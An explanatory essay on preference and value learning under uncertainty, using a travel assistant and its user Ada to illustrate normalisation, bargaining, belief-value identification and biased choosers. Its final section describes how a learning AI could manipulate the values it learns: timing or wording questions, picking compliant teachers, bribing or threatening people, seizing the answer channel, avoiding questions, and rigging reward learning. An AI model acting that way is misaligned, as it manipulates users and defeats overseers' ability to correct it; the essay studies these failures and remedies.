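Giving the two columns "equal say" makes sense if they describe two customers who each deserve consideration. It is an odd aim if both describe Ada, the assistant's only client, because at most one column is true and the assistant has no reason to be fair to the other. Suppose she would either care intensely about the price or care only mildly about the speed. Equalising the columns discards that difference in intensity, which the assistant needed to know. The defence of normalisation is that the assistant usually doesn't know how strongly she would care, and equal spread is a less arbitrary default than whatever numbers the software happened to produce.

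### Bargaining between hypotheses

Tomasik prefers to avoid averaging. He imagines a "moral parliament" in his own mind, where factions with different views bargain over how to divide his resources between their projects. One faction might count a chicken as two-thirds as important as a human and another as a tenth, without either having to accept the average of 0.38.

Dividing resources works for a charity budget, but not for booking a trip, where the assistant must choose one option. For single choices, the best-known bargaining rule is John Nash's. It measures each party's gain relative to what happens if the parties fail to agree, and selects the option with the largest product of gains. To allow for unequal probabilities, we can raise each gain to the power of its probability. If failure to agree means no trip, worth 0 under both hypotheses, the coach scores 8^0.72 × 8^0.28 = 8, the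 train 3.1 and the flight 0. Multiplying the cost column by ten multiplies every score by the same amount, so the order can't change.

The bargaining rule replaces the choice of a unit with the choice of a default, the outcome if the two sides fail to agree. Suppose Ada would lose a deposit if she didn't travel, making that default worth −20 to her if she cares about cost and 0 if she cares about speed. The flight now scores 12.1 and the coach 11.4. The cost-minded side gets less from the bargain because it has more to lose if there is no agreement. That may be how people negotiate, but it is a strange reason to book Ada an expensive flight. Bargaining also doesn't avoid the problem of scale entirely, because it chooses weights for the utility functions indirectly. As Armstrong explains, apart from ties, any outcome that can't be improved under one utility function without making it worse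 under another is also the outcome of maximising some weighted sum of them.

### When the doubt is really empirical

In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules argues that people often mistake factual uncertainty for moral uncertainty. He starts from a problem raised by Holden Karnofsky. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a chicken's interests deserve 1 per cent as much weight as a human's, and a 50 per cent chance that they deserve none. If the human is the unit, a chicken counts for 0.5 per cent of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. If the chicken is the unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so humans take priority almost regardless of the probabilities.

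St. Jules would fix the human unit, because people understand the value of welfare through their own experience. Their suffering feels just as bad whatever neuroscientists discover about its cause. Their uncertainty is about chickens, and how far they have anything similar. He compares resolving it to discovering that ice is water. Someone who valued water would learn that the world contained more of it, but would have no reason to change the value of a litre. The chicken also makes a poor unit because its value might be zero, in which case the value of a human measured in chickens would be infinite or undefined.

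A commenter on *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* asked whether a sentient alien would object to the human unit. St. Jules accepts that his approach could leave different kinds of moral agent in permanent disagreement, but doesn't think this is worse than other moral disagreements. He also accepts that the same problem arises within a single human life. A person may not know whether a certain pain matters twice as much as a certain frustrated wish or half as much, and either could serve as the unit. He suggests doing the calculation separately with each possible unit, then combining the results with a method that doesn't compare units, such as a moral parliament.

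Ada's case fits this argument quite well, since what she wants is a fact about her, but a factual question can still lack a unit. The assistant needs some experience whose importance to her it can hold constant, such as how upset she was when she lost £50 last year. With that, it can measure the value of a saved hour against the experience and treat the rest as ordinary factual uncertainty. If it has only her choice between the flight and the train, it can't tell whether to hold the pound or the hour constant. A designer can always set the scale by writing a fixed overarching goal that gives each of her possible preferences a definite number, as Arbital does with its cake, but the scale is then the designer's choice.

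### The scale inside a reward model

Reward models turn everyone's comparisons into scores in the same units, which seems to avoid the problem. The units come from the noisy-choice formula, which measures how much a person cares by how consistently she chooses. With β fixed at 1, picking one answer over another 73 per cent of the time corresponds to a utility gap of 1 between the two answers, 90 per cent to a gap of 2.2, and 99 per cent to a gap of 4.6.

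Suppose Ada picks the flight over the train 95 per cent of the time, which implies a utility gap of 2.9 if β is 1. Another customer, Ben, picks the train 80 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 1.4. If the company averages their utilities, the flight wins. But Ben may care more than Ada and answer less consistently because he is on a crowded bus. If his β is 0.4, his real gap is 3.5 and the train should win. Pooling the comparisons in one reward model gives the same result as averaging, because the flight wins 57.5 per cent of all the choices. It would win only 49 per cent if Ben answered as carefully as Ada. Both methods therefore give more weight to people who choose more consistently, whether because they have stronger preferences, more time or a better screen.

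The assistant made a similar assumption when it used β = 0.1 for both columns of Ada's table. Multiplying the cost column by ten leaves the posterior at 0.72 only if β for that column falls to 0.01. If β stays at 0.1, a cost-minded Ada would pick the flight over the train only about once in 22,000 choices, so the one flight she took would almost rule out "cost". Using the same β for both columns gives them a common scale and makes her past choices evidence about that scale. The result is reliable only if Ada would be equally careless, per unit of what matters to her, whether she cared about speed or cost.

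### When values and facts are both uncertain

Even a perfect solution to the problem of scale would not settle what "maximise expected value" means for an agent that is uncertain about both values and facts. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, assume that values are fully comparable across utility functions, and show that the phrase still has several meanings, which differ in how much uncertainty the agent treats as resolved before it evaluates an option. "Ex-ante" reasoning evaluates the option with the uncertainty still in place, and "ex-post" reasoning evaluates what would happen once the uncertainty was resolved.

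Their example needs a person who dislikes risk in the sense that she values an equal chance of 4 or 0 at only 1, although the average is 2. Suppose Ada is such a person, whether she cares about speed or cost. The assistant can book a flight that is certain to leave. The flight is worth 4 to her if she cares about speed and 0 if she cares about cost, and the two are equally likely. The assistant can instead book a ferry that is worth 4 to her in calm weather and 0 in a storm, whatever her preferences, and calm and storm are also equally likely. Both bookings offer an equal chance of 4 or 0, but the uncertainty is about her preferences with the flight and about the weather with the ferry.

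| Form of expected value | Resolved before valuing | Flight | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Her tastes | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | Both | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | The weather | 1 | 2 |

The standard form calculates what each booking is worth to Ada under each hypothesis about her tastes, then averages the results. Under either hypothesis, uncertainty about the weather lowers the ferry's value to her from 2 to 1. The flight's value is certain under either hypothesis, so it is not reduced. The standard form therefore applies her dislike of risk to uncertainty about the weather but not to the assistant's uncertainty about her tastes. The reverse form does the opposite. The ex-ante form applies her dislike of risk to both kinds of uncertainty, and the ex-post form applies it to neither.

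Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the forms agree if and only if the agent is certain that a risky option's value is the average value of its outcomes. The numbers in Ada's original table meet this condition because they came from the gambles she would accept. The four forms therefore give the same averages for her trip, and the assistant can sum over states and utility functions in any order. If there is any chance that the user gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the assistant's designer has to decide whether that caution should also apply to the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants.

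## Separating what people want from what they believe

Putting Ada's possible preferences on a common scale settles how to average them, but the assistant also needs the right probabilities. Preference uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty here too, because probabilities about preferences can't be checked directly against what happens. If a forecaster gives fog a 40 per cent chance on each of a hundred days, anyone can count the foggy days afterwards and see whether there were about forty. Whether Ada cares about speed can't be observed in this way, and her bookings, answers and complaints are evidence about it only when interpreted through a choice model.

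### One choice, three posteriors

When Ada took the flight over the train, the noisy-choice formula with β = 0.1 raised the probability of "speed" from 0.5 to 0.72. That calculation assumed she knew the prices. Suppose instead that a cost-minded Ada would have misread the booking page and thought the flight was the cheap option. She would have expected the flight to be worth 10 and the train 0, so she would have picked the flight with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. A speed-minded Ada doesn't care about the price, so her probability of picking the flight stays at 0.69. The posterior for "speed" is then 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.73) = 0.49, so the assistant learns almost nothing about her preference from the choice.

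Or suppose that Ada tends to choose what she likes less, which we represent with a β of −0.1. People who keep giving in to a temptation they regret can behave this way in some of their choices. A speed-minded Ada would pick the flight with probability 0.31 and a cost-minded Ada with probability 0.73, so the posterior for "speed" is 0.30.

| Assumption about Ada | "Speed" after one flight | "Speed" after two flights | Booking after two flights |
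|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the prices and usually picks what she prefers | 0.72 | 0.87 | Flight |
| If cost-minded, she would think the flight is cheap | 0.49 | 0.47 | Coach |
| She tends to pick what she likes less | 0.30 | 0.15 | Train |

After one choice, the assistant books the coach under all three assumptions. After two identical choices, each assumption leads to a different booking. More data of the same kind widens the disagreement. If the mistake about prices persisted, the three posteriors after ten flights would be above 0.999, 0.36 and below 0.001.

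The assistant could spread its probability over several choice models. If it thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a cost-minded Ada would misread the page, and otherwise used the ordinary model, the posterior would be 0.66. But someone has to choose that 20 per cent figure. In his exchange with michaelcohen, Rohin Shah argued more generally that the likelihood, the probability of an observation given a utility function, is "arbitrary and not a fact about the world", so designers cannot ensure that they get it right. michaelcohen agreed that this is a difficulty but wasn't convinced that it is prohibitive.

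Shah's wording may be a little too strong. Psychologists can measure how often people misread a price when told to find the cheapest ticket. Outside such an experiment, whether a click was a mistake depends on what the person wanted, which is what the assistant is trying to find out, so at some point a designer has to decide what counts as a mistake.

### Behaviour fits many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Their term "planner" covers everything that turns her reward function into behaviour, including her biases and errors. Even if an observer knew what she would do in every situation, any reward function could be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour. This is trivial to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward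 function and always output the observed behaviour.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. If a person always acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments removes most of them. If she is irrational, watching her in more environments may not help, because her planner can differ from a rational one in every environment.

The natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find three explanations that are absurd but very short. Applied to Ada, they are:

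- She wants nothing, and her behaviour is a fixed routine.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she succeeds.
- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst option.

Once we have a program for her behaviour, each of these needs only a few more lines. A realistic explanation seems to need many more, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

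All three absurd explanations contain a program for Ada's behaviour. One objection to this part of the argument is that the shortest such program might work by calculating what someone with her actual preferences and biases would do. The realistic explanation would then be part of the absurd ones and could not be much longer than they are. This objection holds only if the shortest description of a person's behaviour contains something like a reward function, and nobody knows whether it does. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic explanation is highly complex.

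The objection doesn't address their other result, that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every utility and also reverse the planner, so that it seeks what it used to avoid, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. In the noisy-choice formula, this means multiplying both β and the utilities by −1, which leaves their product, and therefore the probability of every choice, unchanged.

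A similar ambiguity would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the theorem, considers two physical theories that always make the same predictions. No experiment can change their relative probability, but an engineer can use either one. With preferences, the choice matters a great deal, because an assistant that acted on the reverse of Ada's utilities would book her the worst trip available, even though it would predict her behaviour perfectly.

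But people infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few modest ones will let a machine infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that Ada's β is positive rules out the reversed explanation within the noisy-choice formula, but the assistant still can't tell from this whether she misread the price. A designer also can't simply ask people which of their choices were irrational, because their answers vary between cultures and can change even with the order of the questions.

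Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confident play has persuaded her that his hand is even better. The two preferences are opposites, but each comes with a belief that makes the call sensible. We could tell these explanations apart by checking whether her reasoning relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided that we knew which parts of her brain represented which things. A more practical test is to watch her play when she knows what Bob holds, because then we know whose hand she believes is better.

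### Why probabilities and utilities are hard to separate

Economists face a version of this problem even with perfectly rational people, because those people's choices depend only on each state's probability multiplied by the utility of the outcome in that state.

Suppose Ada expects either a strike or fog on the day of her trip, and she is indifferent between receiving £10 if there is a strike and £15 if there is fog. If a pound is worth the same to her in both cases, she must give the strike a probability of 0.6, since 0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 15. But a strike might leave her paying for a taxi, making a pound worth three times as much to her as it would be in fog. She must then give the strike a probability of only one third, since 1/3 × 3 × 10 = 2/3 × 15. For small sums, both explanations predict the same choice between any two bets on the strike and the fog.

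Utility that varies in this way with the state of the world is called "state-dependent". *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general result for two states. We can attribute to a person any probability strictly between 0 and 1 and rescale her utilities in the two states so that her choices stay the same, so her choices between bets can't identify her beliefs. *The shape of incomplete preferences* points out that the classic definitions of subjective probability, by Savage and by Anscombe and Aumann, have the same weakness. They derive a person's probabilities from her choices by assuming that a given outcome has the same utility in every state, which her choices can't test.

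*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes the two problems as a "duality". If we know how much more a pound is worth to a person in one state than in the other, we can work out her probabilities, and vice versa.

The ambiguity often doesn't matter to an economist. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) notes that someone who only wants to predict which insurance a person will buy can safely assume state-independent utility, because all the rival accounts make the same predictions. A value learner usually needs more than a prediction, because it may know things that the person doesn't. Suppose the assistant has a reliable forecast that gives a strike a probability of 0.2 and fog 0.8, and can get Ada either £20 in a strike or £10 in fog. If a pound is worth the same to her in both cases, she should take the £10 in fog, since 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.2 × 20 = 4. If a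 pound matters three times as much in a strike, the £20 is worth 3 × 4 = 12 and she should take that. The assistant therefore has to separate Ada's beliefs from her values before it can correct her beliefs and serve her values. According to *Belief identification by proxy*, assuming state-independent utility is a reasonable way to do this only if we are confident that the person has no stake in which state occurs, but a traveller clearly has a stake in a rail strike.

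Researchers can sometimes infer people's beliefs from their behaviour when their goals are obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study of professional tennis players that assumed they wanted to win. The study could then use the directions of their serves to recover their beliefs about how each direction affected their chances of winning a game. To recover rewards, researchers more often assume that people's beliefs about the environment are correct, then add further assumptions about the rewards. If those further assumptions are wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still recover the wrong rewards, and its predictions may then fail when the environment changes.

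### What uncertain decisions reveal

If the assistant knows what Ada believes, watching her take risks is especially useful. When she knows there will be fog, she takes the train, and when she knows there will be a strike, she takes the flight. She would do this whether a cancelled flight were slightly worse for her than a slow train or a hundred times worse. But if she relies on a forecast, the chance of fog at which she switches from the flight to the train shows the ratio between the two losses she risks. Taking the train in a strike gives her 8 less utility than the flight would, and taking the flight in fog gives her 10 less than the train would. Her expected losses are equal when the probability of fog is 8 / (8 + 10) ≈ 0.44, so she switches at 44 per cent. If she switched at 10 per cent, the ratio would be 1 to 9.

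Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out how many decisions an observer needs to see. Their main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one has a cost of c, and failing to treat one who is has a cost of 1 − c. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. An observer can find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after seeing

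log(2/δ) / (p × ε) decisions,

where p measures how many cases fall close to the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to locate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough.

The method also tolerates some kinds of systematic error. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same formula gives the number of decisions needed, with p now measured from the probabilities based on those two readings. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the number can rise with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions, and the proof needs further technical conditions. Laidlaw and Russell argue that overlooking information is more realistic than the random mistakes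 in the noisy-choice formula, since a doctor doesn't randomly send home a patient who is plainly having a heart attack.

The results assume that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities, and that the doctor maximises expected utility as far as her information allows. The first assumption removes the ambiguity between beliefs and values, but the results are wrong if it is false. Suppose Ada always thinks fog is twice as likely as forecast, so she switches to the train when the forecast probability reaches 22 per cent. An assistant that assumed she believed the forecast would conclude that a cancelled flight is 3.5 times as bad for her as an unnecessary train journey, when it is 1.25 times as bad.

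### Inferring mistakes along with preferences

An alternative is to treat a person's beliefs and biases as unknowns and infer them together with her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated people walking through a small neighbourhood to find somewhere to eat. Each hypothesis in the model specifies how much the person values each restaurant, what she believes about which ones are open, how random her choices are, and whether she is prone to temptation.

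They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, so a person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A "naive" person doesn't expect to change her mind, whereas a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

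In one case, a woman sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If doughnuts were all she wanted, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. Under the model, either her choices are very random, or she is naive and prefers the cafe, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. In another case, a woman takes a longer route to the cafe. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know had closed. The model allows for both explanations. If she strongly believed that the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew that it was closed, her route is not evidence of whether she likes them.

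In the most striking case, a walker went to the doughnut shop on two trips and the cafe on one. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts, but Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also chose the cafe, but a split of 27 to 23 could easily be chance. An experiment with 120 people gave better support. The participants had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

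These experiments tested whether the model's inferences matched those of human judges, who may be wrong about what a stranger wants. The model includes only the biases that its programmers listed, and initially treats every strength of those biases within a fixed range as equally likely. If a person has a bias that isn't on the list, the model can only attribute the resulting behaviour to noise, a false belief or something she wants.

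False beliefs also matter when people judge an AI system's work. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who sees only part of what a system did and scores what she believes happened. A developer who knows how she forms those beliefs can look for a reward function that explains her scores, then apply it to what the system actually did. Suppose Ada rates bookings from a confirmation email that leaves out the luggage fee. If the assistant is designed to assume that she takes the displayed price for the full cost, it can learn from her ratings how much money matters to her, then include the fee when it evaluates bookings. The method fails when several reward functions fit her scores equally well but assign different values to what the system actually did. For example, if the emails never mention legroom, Ada's ratings can't show how much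 she values it.

### Biases that help and biases that mislead

A bias that the system knows about need not make a person's preferences harder to infer. If the assistant knows that Ada's β is −0.1, it learns exactly as much from her choice as it would if β were 0.1. The posteriors of 0.72 and 0.30 swap, so choosing the train is now evidence for "speed" and choosing the flight is evidence for "cost".

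Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that some biases can reveal more about a person's reward function than perfect rationality does. They tested simulated people, because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function. Asking people for theirs would require assumptions about how biases affect the answers. They gave the simulated people a range of biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how much probability the system then assigned to the true reward function.

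One test simulated a driver who had to merge between two other cars and whose reward function was one of four equally likely candidates. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, he behaved much the same under all four, and the system gave the true one a typical probability of 0.25, no better than a guess. When he planned only three steps ahead, that probability rose to 0.50, because a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, which revealed what he wanted. In small random environments, all but one of the biases made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, at some strength. But the researchers tried many strengths for each bias, and some made inference worse, so the results don't show that people's actual biases help.

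The benefit also disappears if the system has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' system treated biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The same would happen to an assistant that used β = 0.1 when Ada's β was really −0.1, because most of her choices would move it towards the wrong hypothesis. The system often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It still has to learn which kind of bias a person has, though, and Chan and colleagues note that an earlier attempt by Shah and others to learn biases from data brought only a very limited benefit.

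### People who are still learning

All of these methods assume that a person's way of choosing is fixed. But someone who has just moved to a new city may try every route to work before she settles on one, so her early choices are weak evidence of what she will turn out to like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences by seeing what she does but not how much she enjoys it.

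They first assume only that she has "no regret", meaning the average gap between what she gets and what the best option would have given her shrinks towards zero. An assistant can then do almost as well by recommending whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total shortfall in the simplest setting is at most 1 more than the limit on hers. But it may learn nothing about her other preferences. A traveller who always takes the flight might like it far more than the alternatives, or might like all three services equally, and she would have no regret either way. If the airline cancels the route, the assistant won't know what to book instead.

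An observer can recover the full reward function under stronger assumptions. Suppose Ada chooses by the noisy-choice formula, using her current estimate of how good each option is, and her estimates approach the truth quickly enough. She will keep taking worse options at a steady rate, and the assistant can work out the differences in utility from how often she takes each one. If β is 0.1 and she settles into taking the flight 50 per cent of the time, the coach 30 per cent and the train 20 per cent, then the flight is worth about 5.1 more to her than the coach, and the coach about 4.1 more than the train. Her early choices distort these figures, but they make up a shrinking share of the record.

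These results are theorems, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test them on people. The stronger result requires that the assistant know β and that Ada keep making mistakes at a predictable rate for as long as it watches her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that the noisy-choice formula doesn't model exploration. If Ada takes the coach ten times out of curiosity, an assistant using the formula will treat those trips as a sign that she likes it. She might also form a low opinion of the coach after one bad journey and never revise it. Her estimates would then never approach the truth, and the assistant would learn her mistaken opinion instead of the coach's real value to her.

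## How a system can influence the values it learns

So far the assistant has mostly watched Ada choose, but it also decides when to question her and what to show her, which gives it some control over the evidence it learns from. Suppose the flight is full. If Ada cares about speed, the best remaining option is the coach, worth 8 to her. If she cares about cost, it is the train, worth 10. An assistant that scores its work by whatever preference it ends up attributing to her will do better if she says "cost", and it could make that answer more likely by asking on the day her credit-card bill arrives. According to Armstrong, a capable system could also choose whom to ask, question people when they are tired or word its questions ambiguously. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers.

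Beliefs about facts don't offer the same opportunity if the system follows Bayes's rule. Suppose the probability of a rail strike is 0.6, with fog otherwise, and the assistant can check a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. The forecast will predict a strike with probability 0.56, which would raise the assistant's probability of a strike to 0.86, or fog with probability 0.44, which would lower it to 0.27. The weighted average of these two results is 0.6 again. The assistant can expect the forecast to change its probability, but not to raise or lower it on average, because it should already have made any change it could expect.

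A system that learns values while it operates already acts on some values, which can give it a reason to influence or avoid further learning.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can ask its programmer which function is correct without losing any utility, and it will then act on the answer.

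If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because their expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake's is only 0.5. Whether asking is better depends on which values the agent uses to judge what it will do afterwards. If it uses its present values, then half the time the programmer will say "cake", and the agent will bake a cake that it now values at 0.5. The other half, the programmer will say "death", and the agent will cause three deaths that it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so the agent doesn't ask.

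The agent's mistake is to judge its later actions by its current values, which it will have corrected by then. If it judges each outcome by the values that are correct in the world where it happens, the cake is worth 1 and the three deaths are worth 3. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier post about the example, calculates that asking then scores 2. The agent therefore asks, and the gain of 0.5 is the ordinary value of information.

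The problem returns if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake", but its values change only when it hears an answer. If it asks, it will bake a cake worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and causing three deaths still scores 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, the incentive would reverse, and it would give up some utility to make the programmer confirm "cake".

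| How the agent judges its options | Asking | Not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values correct in each world | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, but it foresees "cake" and doesn't update | 1 | 1.5 |

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every action a and every utility function u,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct).

The agent can still learn a lot, but its actions can't change the average of the beliefs it might end up with. An agent that meets this condition and knows that the programmer would say "cake" must already value cake. Three deaths are then worth 0 to it whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* pointed out that the problem seems to go away if a description of a "world" includes what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies.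 "The programmer would say cake" is then true even if nobody asks, and the agent can update on it like any other fact.

### Messages that mix facts and values

Conservation of expected ethics is not enough to keep an agent willing to ask about its values when the answer combines a fact with a value. Suppose an agent thinks two things are equally likely to be the right one to make. It can make three of one or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. If it doesn't ask which is right, it expects to make three of the easier thing and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it knows that a reliable source, if asked, would say that the right thing is the harder one. It would then make one of that thing and score 1, so it prefers not to ask.

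This agent meets the condition because cake and death are interchangeable in the example, so the average probability that cake is right stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does. But asking makes that probability depend on how hard cake is to make, which otherwise has no bearing on it. After the agent asks, cake is right only if it is hard to make.

Armstrong therefore requires the same equality to hold given any fact h:

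E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h).

If asking would show that the easy option is wrong, the agent must already believe that it is, so it can't gain by staying silent. An agent that meets this stronger condition never avoids a lesson that has no downside, but it seeks lessons only to make better decisions. A designer might want it to be more eager to learn, at least early on, but Armstrong warned that an extra desire to learn values would give it a reason to avoid people who might make it unlearn some of them. He did not know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

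He also proposed a cruder design that compensates the agent for changes in its values. When the agent switches from one utility function to another, it receives a constant equal to the utility it expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one. For example, an agent that expects 3 from causing deaths and would expect 1 after switching to valuing cake receives 2 for the switch, so it has no reason to resist or seek it. But the agent also ignores what it will value later, so just before a switch to cake it would throw away all its flour for the smallest gain in deaths.

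### Rigging and influence

An agent may also be able to choose its teacher. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, a hundred people named Harry would answer "cake" and one named Gertrude would answer "death". If deaths are easier to produce and the agent treats any answer as final, it has a reason to look for Gertrude.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cases. In its main example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent, and treats the answer as final. The child's reward will be 10 if the parent's answer is banker but only 1 if it is doctor, because banking is the easier career to succeed in.

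They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. They call it "uninfluenceable" if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, so that the agent's experience only helps it to work out which environment it is in:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history), summing over the possible environments.

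Whether the child's learning process has these properties depends on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Yes | No |
| The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

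If the parents agree, the child learns something that was already true, whichever parent it asks. If the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. If their answers are independent and both parents are equally likely to recommend banking, the child can't make that recommendation more likely by choosing whom to ask. But the mother might still say "banker" if asked, and the father "doctor". The right career then depends on which parent the child asks as well as on the environment.

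A chess example shows why an unriggable process can still be a problem. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward functions and then tries to lose.

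A riggable learning process can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father is better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process would lead to one if the same lessons were matched to a suitably different set of reward functions.

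Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and a partial converse holds. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history and therefore the same best behaviour. But this second process can be very artificial. When the parents answer independently, in one such process the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's if both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's if they would disagree. A child that hears "banker" from one parent doesn't know what the other would say, so it averages these two functions and gets exactly the banker's. The chess agent also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, which would swap the reward functions too, so fixing the target in advance helps only if it is the target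 the designer meant.

### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. They imagine an agent that must pursue the goal written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the goal an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is, but if somebody will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own goal first. Now suppose the agent must instead pursue the goal that people would have written if they had never switched it on. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but that won't change its target. In the general version, the designer chooses a default policy, and the right reward function in each environment is whatever the original process would have learned under that policy.

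The researchers tested this repair in a small grid world. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The original agent gives each career a probability of 0.5 until it asks a parent. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the repaired agent takes her answer as correct. The researchers judged both agents by that answer.

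| The parents' answers | What the original agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Repaired agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent (unknown) | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
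| The same from both (unknown) | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows that the mother would say "banker", it still walks over to ask her, because only a spoken answer changes its values. When it knows that both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer, and half the time his answer differs from the one the mother would have given.

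The repaired agent does better partly because the researchers decided that the mother was right. If the default policy had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct. Choosing the default policy is therefore a value judgment that somebody has to make before the system runs. The designer also has to define in advance what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so protecting the target makes mistakes in the target harder to correct.

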